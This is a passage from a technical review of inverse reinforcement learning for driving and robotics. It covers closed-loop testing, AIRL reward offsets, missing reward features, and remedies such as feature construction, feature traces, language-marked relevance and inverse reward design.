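| Each world in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One world only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One world only, copying actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing the training worlds carefully mattered most when some of them were redundant. With only one training world, the recovered reward did worse than copying the expert's actions, although a recovered reward is supposed to have the advantage in new worlds. In another experiment, with 100 random mazes, the learner needed 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes to reach the same loss that took 100 when it went through them in turn.

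The paper's theorem for new worlds shows why variety in the training worlds matters. The bound on the loss has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. More demonstrations cannot reduce the second, because it comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new world but cannot be learned from any of the training worlds.

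These methods can only look for worlds that distinguish between the learner's candidate rewards. If the learner's feature list contains street width but not cyclists, every candidate reward scores a wide street the same with or without a cyclist, so the methods could find a town with cyclists on wide streets only by chance.

### Recorded, replayed and closed-loop driving

Researchers who model human drivers often start with recordings, and there are different ways to test a model with them.

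| Test | How other road users behave | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on recorded data | As recorded, and the model never drives | Errors that build up once the model drives |
| Replay | As recorded, whatever the model does | Whether others would have braked or made room |
| Closed-loop simulation | They react to the model | Reactions and costs that the simulator lacks |

Scoring on recorded data compares the model's choice in each situation with the driver's. The next situation always comes from the recording, so a small steering error doesn't affect what follows. In replay, the model controls a car but the other cars follow their recorded paths, so they don't react to it. In Huang and colleagues' test, for example, the car behind never braked.

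In a closed-loop simulation, the model's actions change what happens next. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained to copy recorded actions with one trained with AIRL. Each model controlled every road user for ten seconds, starting from situations that drones had recorded. On a set of 88,540 recorded trajectories from eight locations, the copying model ended an average of 7.75 metres from the recorded positions and the AIRL model 7.86 metres. Despite these similar distances, 14.7% of the copying model's vehicles hit another vehicle, compared with 1.1% for the AIRL model. Small errors had taken the copying model into situations that were rare or absent in its data, and it had not learned to recover from them.

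The same study found a flaw in the reward that AIRL learns. The classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from a real driver, and the policy receives the reward

r = ln D − ln(1 − D)

If the classifier gives an action a 10% chance of being real, the reward is −2.2. A good classifier usually recognises simulated driving, so the average reward is negative and a simulated driver's total reward tends to fall the longer it drives. In training, a run ends when a vehicle crashes or leaves the road, so crashing early limits the loss.

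An earlier version of the method added 5 to the reward at every step, so that continuing to drive usually gave a higher total reward than crashing. But the amount needed depends on the classifier. If D is 10%, each further step adds 2.8 to the total. If a better classifier lowers D to 1%, a step adds only 0.4, and at 0.5% it subtracts 0.3, so crashing again gives the higher total. Improving the classifier therefore weakened the incentive to avoid crashes, even with the same recorded drivers.

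Konstantinidis and colleagues instead recalculate the added amount in each round n of training:

c(n) = target reward − average classifier reward in round n

This keeps the average reward per step at a level the designer chooses. They compared the fixed and adjustable amounts on the same AIRL model, using their own dataset and the public INTERACTION dataset. The errors are distances from the recorded position after ten seconds.

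| Training and test data | Collisions, fixed | Collisions, adjustable | Error, fixed | Error, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dataset | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| Trained on own dataset, tested on INTERACTION | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

The adjustment reduced collisions in all three comparisons, but it made the simulated drivers less realistic when training and testing both used INTERACTION. The researchers chose the target by trying different values. Raising it reduced collisions, but beyond a certain point it also made the simulated drivers less like the recorded ones.

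Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if behaviour cannot change how long a run lasts, as in the highway example. If a crash can end the run, the constant rewards staying on the road. Some of the model's caution then comes from a constant the designers set, much as Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions. A low collision rate therefore does not show that the classifier recovered the drivers' fear of crashing.

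Testing on INTERACTION after training on the other dataset is useful because the training data came mostly from Germany, while INTERACTION also includes data from China and the United States. But Konstantinidis and colleagues ran the trained policy on the new roads instead of training a new one there with the recovered reward. The results therefore show how well the driving behaviour transfers, but provide little evidence about the reward.

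### When the simulation shares the learner's omissions

A simulated demonstrator cannot reveal a missing feature if researchers build its reward from the learner's features. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the learner knows. In its experiments, the learner has a separate feature for every state and every action. Kleine Buening and colleagues' maze learner can likewise assign a value to every square. These experiments test how well a method chooses among rewards it can express and do not test feature misspecification.

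The demonstrator can also follow the behavioural model that the learner assumes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a learner gains no information from a maze with no solution, but the active learner often chose such mazes. Its simulated expert acts completely at random when it cannot reach any goal, as the learner assumes, so the learner correctly infers that all the squares within reach are equally good. A person in the same maze might search for a gap in the wall or give up, and a learner with the same assumption would then draw the wrong conclusion.

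Researchers can avoid this by giving the demonstrator features that the learner lacks. Tien and colleagues did so by hiding the food from their reward learner, and Haug and colleagues did so in their grid tests of the teaching risk. In the cyclist example, the simulated driver should care about cyclists, the learner's list should contain only delay and street width, and the test should include cyclists on wide streets. If any of these is missing, the test may not expose the mistake.

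Even then, a researcher can only withhold a feature she has thought of. A simulator without cyclists cannot be used to test whether a reward accounts for them. If the simulator includes cyclists but counts only collisions, a car that passes them fast and close without hitting them will still get a perfect score.

Passing a well-designed test shows that the method can recover a useful reward from this kind of demonstrator, with these features, in worlds like the ones tested, but not that the same features are enough when the demonstrators are people. A failure can be more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method with human drivers if it fails even with all the right features and the right behavioural model.

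With real people, there is no true reward to compare with, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards from different methods or datasets with each other, since a reward that several methods recover is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence, though, when all the methods use the same feature list. If the list includes street width but not cyclists, and the recordings come from the training town, every good method will wrongly give weight to street width, and their agreement will be misleading. Knox and colleagues' sanity checks don't require a true reward, but they are only a partial test.

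Researchers can still test a recovered reward's predictions by putting a person in a driving simulator. In the cyclist example, the stand-in reward predicts that the driver will slow for 27% of cyclists on wide streets, but he actually slows for 88%. The probability that he slows in at least seven of ten such encounters is 98% under the true reward and less than 1% under the stand-in. Ten encounters would usually expose the error, but only if researchers thought to include cyclists on wide streets.

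## Learning the features or asking people for them

A driving simulator can reveal a wrong feature list only if someone suspects which feature is wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to depend less on the designer's list. An algorithm can build features from data, or a neural network can replace the list. People can teach a missing feature by moving the robot or describing what matters. A robot can also treat its reward as incomplete and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

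### Building features from smaller parts

If a designer lists "keeps speed" and "cyclist present" as separate features, no weighting of the two can express a dislike of passing cyclists at speed. A weight on "cyclist present" has no effect on the driver's choice, because the cyclist is there whether or not the driver slows. The reward needs a feature that is 1 only when both are true.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that builds such combinations from a large collection of simple components. In each round, FIRL first assigns every state a reward, choosing rewards that would account for the demonstrations. It then groups states with similar rewards, using yes-or-no questions about the components. Each group corresponds to a combination such as "in the right lane and at speed 3", which becomes a feature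 in the next round.

"Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant component features. One demonstrator was a "lawful" driver, who did not speed in the right lane. The table gives results on a new stretch of road.

| Method | Wrong predictions | Gap in feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
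| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

MMPBoost also builds features, but it compares only the demonstrated path with the best path under its current reward, whereas FIRL considers every state. With a favourable starting feature, MMPBoost matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly and made only slightly more prediction errors than FIRL. But the researchers observed that the resulting car sometimes sped in the right lane.

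Levine and colleagues note that a reward built this way can transfer to any new environment where the components are well defined. The components still limit what the reward can express. If none of them detects cyclists, no combination of them can either. But a combination such as "narrow street in the morning rush" might correlate with the presence of cyclists better than street width alone, and so hide the omission.

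### Ranking candidates by correlation

A computer can also generate the candidate features. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every measurement in the state, its square, and the product of every pair, so four measurements give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the demonstrator's average for every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the demonstrator visits.

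To shorten the list, they use the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability is its reward minus a constant. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each recorded trajectory's probability from how common its states are in the data.
2. Score each candidate separately by how strongly its total along a trajectory is related to the trajectory's log-probability.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and fit their weights by maximum entropy.

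The researchers tested this on three simulated control tasks, with 100 to 200 demonstrations each. The table gives the true reward of the resulting policies, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random choice of candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
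| Chosen by the method | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark policy trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Only the automatically chosen features worked on all three tasks. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the full list of features did much worse than the shorter one, possibly because of accidental correlations. The features picked by hand failed on two tasks, although the researchers had refined them by trial and error.

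Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, extended the method to simulated walking robots and to products of up to three measurements. The half-cheetah's state has 17 measurements, which give 1,139 candidate features. The final reward has 12 terms, and an engineer can read and edit it. One term is 1.59 times the forward velocity. When the researchers doubled this coefficient, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the speed fell to 0.09.

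Policies trained on these short rewards also scored higher than policies from AIRL, the adversarial method, whose reward network had 609 parameters. They scored 5,514 against AIRL's 5,264 for the half-cheetah and 3,108 against 1,856 for a two-legged walker. The researchers point out that adversarial methods need a lot of data, so this result may not hold with larger datasets.

Every term in the half-cheetah's recovered reward is a proxy. The true reward counted distance travelled and penalised torque, but the learner had access to neither. Forward velocity is an excellent proxy for distance. Joint speeds are a weaker proxy for torque, because a robot pushing against an obstacle uses a lot of torque while its joints barely move. The recovered and true rewards had a correlation of 0.78, but the researchers calculated it on the expert's own trajectories, where such situations may never occur.

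Choosing features by correlation cannot distinguish what a driver cares about from a feature that merely occurs alongside it. In the training town, where every cyclist rides on a narrow street, "keeps speed on a narrow street" and "keeps speed past a cyclist" get the same score. The ranking also assumes that every trajectory comes from the same set of options. If the driver meets roadworks on one trip in a hundred, that trip is improbable whatever he does, so the method may select features that describe unusual traffic instead of his preferences.

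### Letting a neural network find the features

A neural network can learn a reward directly from raw measurements such as positions and speeds, combining them as needed. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) argue in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that no designer can list in advance everything users might care about in a real task. A network can also avoid some errors of functional form. For example, it can represent a driver's preference for travelling at 50 km/h rather than as fast as possible, which a weighted sum of the same measurements cannot.

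The designer still has to choose the network's inputs and can leave out something important, as Tien and colleagues did on purpose when they hid the food. Adding more inputs is also risky, because some will correlate with the reward by accident. Such correlations made their reaching robot spin even though its reward network had high test accuracy, and the robot's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

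Researchers call this reliance on accidental correlations "causal confusion". They first studied it in systems that copy actions directly. According to Tien and colleagues, De Haan and colleagues found in 2019 that giving such systems extra information could make them copy less well. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* connects causal confusion with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's behaviour fits a goal other than the intended one.

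Imperfect labels made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose noisily, gave too little weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both movements were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With either noisy choices or skipped pairs, the network's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting robots did far worse.

The EPIC distance between rewards helps explain this. On the training movements, the rewards learned from imperfect labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels, but they were farther from it on the movements that robots made after optimising the learned rewards. An engineer who checked only the training data would therefore have preferred the worse reward.

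Tien and colleagues tried to fix the problem by penalising the robot for straying from the training data, but it performed even worse because it learned to exploit the penalty too. They suspect that other versions of the idea could work.

### Teaching a new feature by hand

Bobu and Wiggert's team proposed asking people to teach the robot the missing feature directly. Their method, feature-expansive reward learning (FERL), begins when a person pushes the robot and the robot's situational confidence is low. The robot then asks for *feature traces*, which are short movements from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

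A neural network φ learns the feature from comparisons. Every position in a trace should have a higher value than the positions after it, and since people are imprecise, the method uses the same exponential rule as Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The method also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. Ten traces of 39 positions each give 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between the starts or ends of different traces, so a few minutes of teaching can produce a lot of data. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0. It then returns to the push its earlier features could not explain, updates the weight and plans a new path.

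The researchers first taught a real seven-jointed arm themselves. They compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, using three tasks, each with one missing feature. The network also received the known features, and its demonstrations were longer than FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and only FERL improved consistently with more data. One likely reason is that good demonstrations avoid the space above the laptop, while traces start there.

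In the user study, 12 people taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The resulting features were much closer in accuracy to the researchers' own than to an untrained network. The difference between users and researchers was not statistically significant, but with 12 people this does not show that they were equally good. Rewards that used the users' features were also more accurate than those a network learned from expert demonstrations. However, the researchers supplied the pushes that set the features' weights.

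The participants all had technical backgrounds, and Bobu and colleagues told them which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people can identify what is bothering them and then demonstrate it. The researchers expect difficulty with abstract features such as comfort and with features that change abruptly, such as strict limits.

Accidental correlations were a problem here too. The robot's raw state was 27 position values and the orientation of its hand, and the researchers found it surprisingly hard to train a feature on positions and orientations together. They used one or the other, so they had to know which kind mattered.

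*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the approach to learning from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them. In this version, no failed correction prompts the person to teach a missing feature, so they have to think of all the relevant features beforehand.

### Putting the concern into words

It is often easier to say "stay away from the laptop" than to demonstrate it in ten directions. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number in the robot's state as relevant or irrelevant. The reward network then trains on the usual maximum-entropy objective plus a penalty:

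penalty = Σ abs(reward after changing input j − reward before), summed over every irrelevant input j

The network can still use an input that the language model marked as irrelevant, but only if the better fit outweighs the penalty. In the cyclist example, the language model would mark street width as irrelevant based on the instruction "be careful around cyclists". The learner could then put the weight on cyclists even if cyclists and street width always coincided in the recordings, in which case no amount of data from the training town alone could separate their effects.

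The researchers tested this on a robot arm that carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Its state had 19 numbers, and the simulated users had preferences about up to five features. A network that received the instructions but no relevance marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to judge pairs of movements as well as Masked IRL. On the real arm, with two experts demonstrating, the marks reduced the loss of true reward by 44.8% compared with that network. Perfect marks would have reduced it by 59.4%.

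The language model made mistakes, especially with vague instructions such as "stay away" or "table". To clarify these instructions, a second model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person might have meant. Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of inputs marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that the model marked |
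|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many unnecessary marks, but the language model still missed about one relevant input in eight. Missing a relevant input is the more serious mistake, because the penalty then trains the network to ignore something the person cares about. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting unmarked inputs to zero, which turns every missed input into an omitted feature. This worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks, particularly with many demonstrations. For clarified instructions, the researchers trained the reward networks on the most accurate of five attempts at clarification, an advantage the networks would not have in practice.

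Masked IRL can remove features but cannot add any. If someone says "keep away from the candle" and the state does not include the candle's position, there is no feature to mark as relevant. The model is also prompted to choose among the visible objects when it clarifies an instruction, so it might take a vague "stay away" to mean "stay away from the laptop".

Language models can write new features too. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as a computer program, and an evolutionary search improves it using expert trajectories. The paper reports accurate rewards in simulated robotics, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. An engineer inspecting the program could see a line that penalises speed on narrow streets, but would still have to realise that the driver cares about cyclists rather than street width.

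### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot can also act more safely without finding the missing feature. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward by hand and tests it in a training environment. The robot assumes only that the written reward leads to good behaviour in that environment, and treats it as evidence about the true reward.

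Let φ̃ be the feature expectations that the written reward w̃ produces in training. The probability that a designer with true weights w* would write w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about w*. In practice, the robot can approximate this belief by working out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then running inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

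In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so she forgets to include it in the reward, but lava covers 5% of the test map. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives the robot no information about what that weight should be.

How cautiously a robot acts when it is uncertain about a weight depends on how it plans. Suppose a car's designer lists delay as the only reward feature and tests the car on roads without cyclists. The car treats weights of −3, 0 and +3 for passing a cyclist at speed as equally likely. Slowing down scores −1 because of the delay. A car that plans with the average weight, 0, keeps its speed, while one that plans for the worst case, −3, slows down.

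Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning, which scores each step by its lowest reward under any plausible set of weights. The result depends on which situation is assigned zero reward. If doing nothing has zero reward, the robot does nothing unless another action is better under every plausible set of weights. Setting zero at the average feature values from training worked best of the options they tried.

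Planning for the worst case also helps against stand-ins if the robot has a feature for what actually matters. Suppose a car has features for both cyclists and street width, and has learned in the training town that one of them has a weight of −3, but not which one. If it plans for the worst case, it slows for either. In a town where cyclists ride equally on both kinds of street, it loses 0.25 in value per choice, compared with 0.75 for a car that trusts the street-width reward. In a town where they ride only on wide streets, the losses are 0.5 and 1.5.

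In a harder version of the lava test, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values differed by terrain. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. When the reward relied instead on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, all methods did much worse, because the classifier could easily misclassify lava as the target. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls the results promising for avoiding side effects "on toy problems".

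The method needs a prior that gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set the designer chose from, so the robot can consider concerns that she could not have written down, as long as it can represent them. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

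### Comparing the remedies

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so the table shows what each approach requires rather than which performs best.

| Remedy | Data in the experiments | Human effort | Readability | Can it reveal an unlisted concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building or selecting features | 100 to 200 demonstrations per task in the 2024 studies | Choosing the measurements | High | Only a combination of existing measurements |
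| Neural network | Up to 52,326 labelled pairs per task | Choosing inputs and providing labels or demonstrations | Low | It may use the concern but does not name it |
| Feature traces | About 10 traces per feature | Noticing the concern and demonstrating it | The person can name the feature, but a network computes it | Yes, if the robot's inputs register it |
| Language | 10 demonstrations per preference in the main simulation | Describing what matters | High for relevance marks and code, low for a reward network | A person can name it, but Masked IRL cannot add it |
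| Inverse reward design | One written reward and its training environment | Writing the reward | Moderate, as a range of possible weights | It can prompt caution but does not identify the concern |

Suppose that in the training town the car's camera registers cyclists, but the designer listed only delay and street width. Feature selection and a neural network could use the camera data, but the recordings give them no basis for choosing cyclists over street width as the feature. FERL would not ask for a feature, because its confidence stays high when street width explains everything the driver does. It could ask only after the car moved to another town and a passenger objected to how it passed a cyclist. An instruction that mentions cyclists would help immediately, if the passenger thought to give one.

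If the car has no camera, none of these methods can recover the passenger's concern about cyclists from the car's inputs. Feature traces could even create a new stand-in, because a passenger who tried to teach "close to a cyclist" on familiar roads might teach the car to avoid the places where cyclists usually ride. An instruction is still useful, because an engineer who reads "you passed that cyclist too fast" knows which sensor to add.
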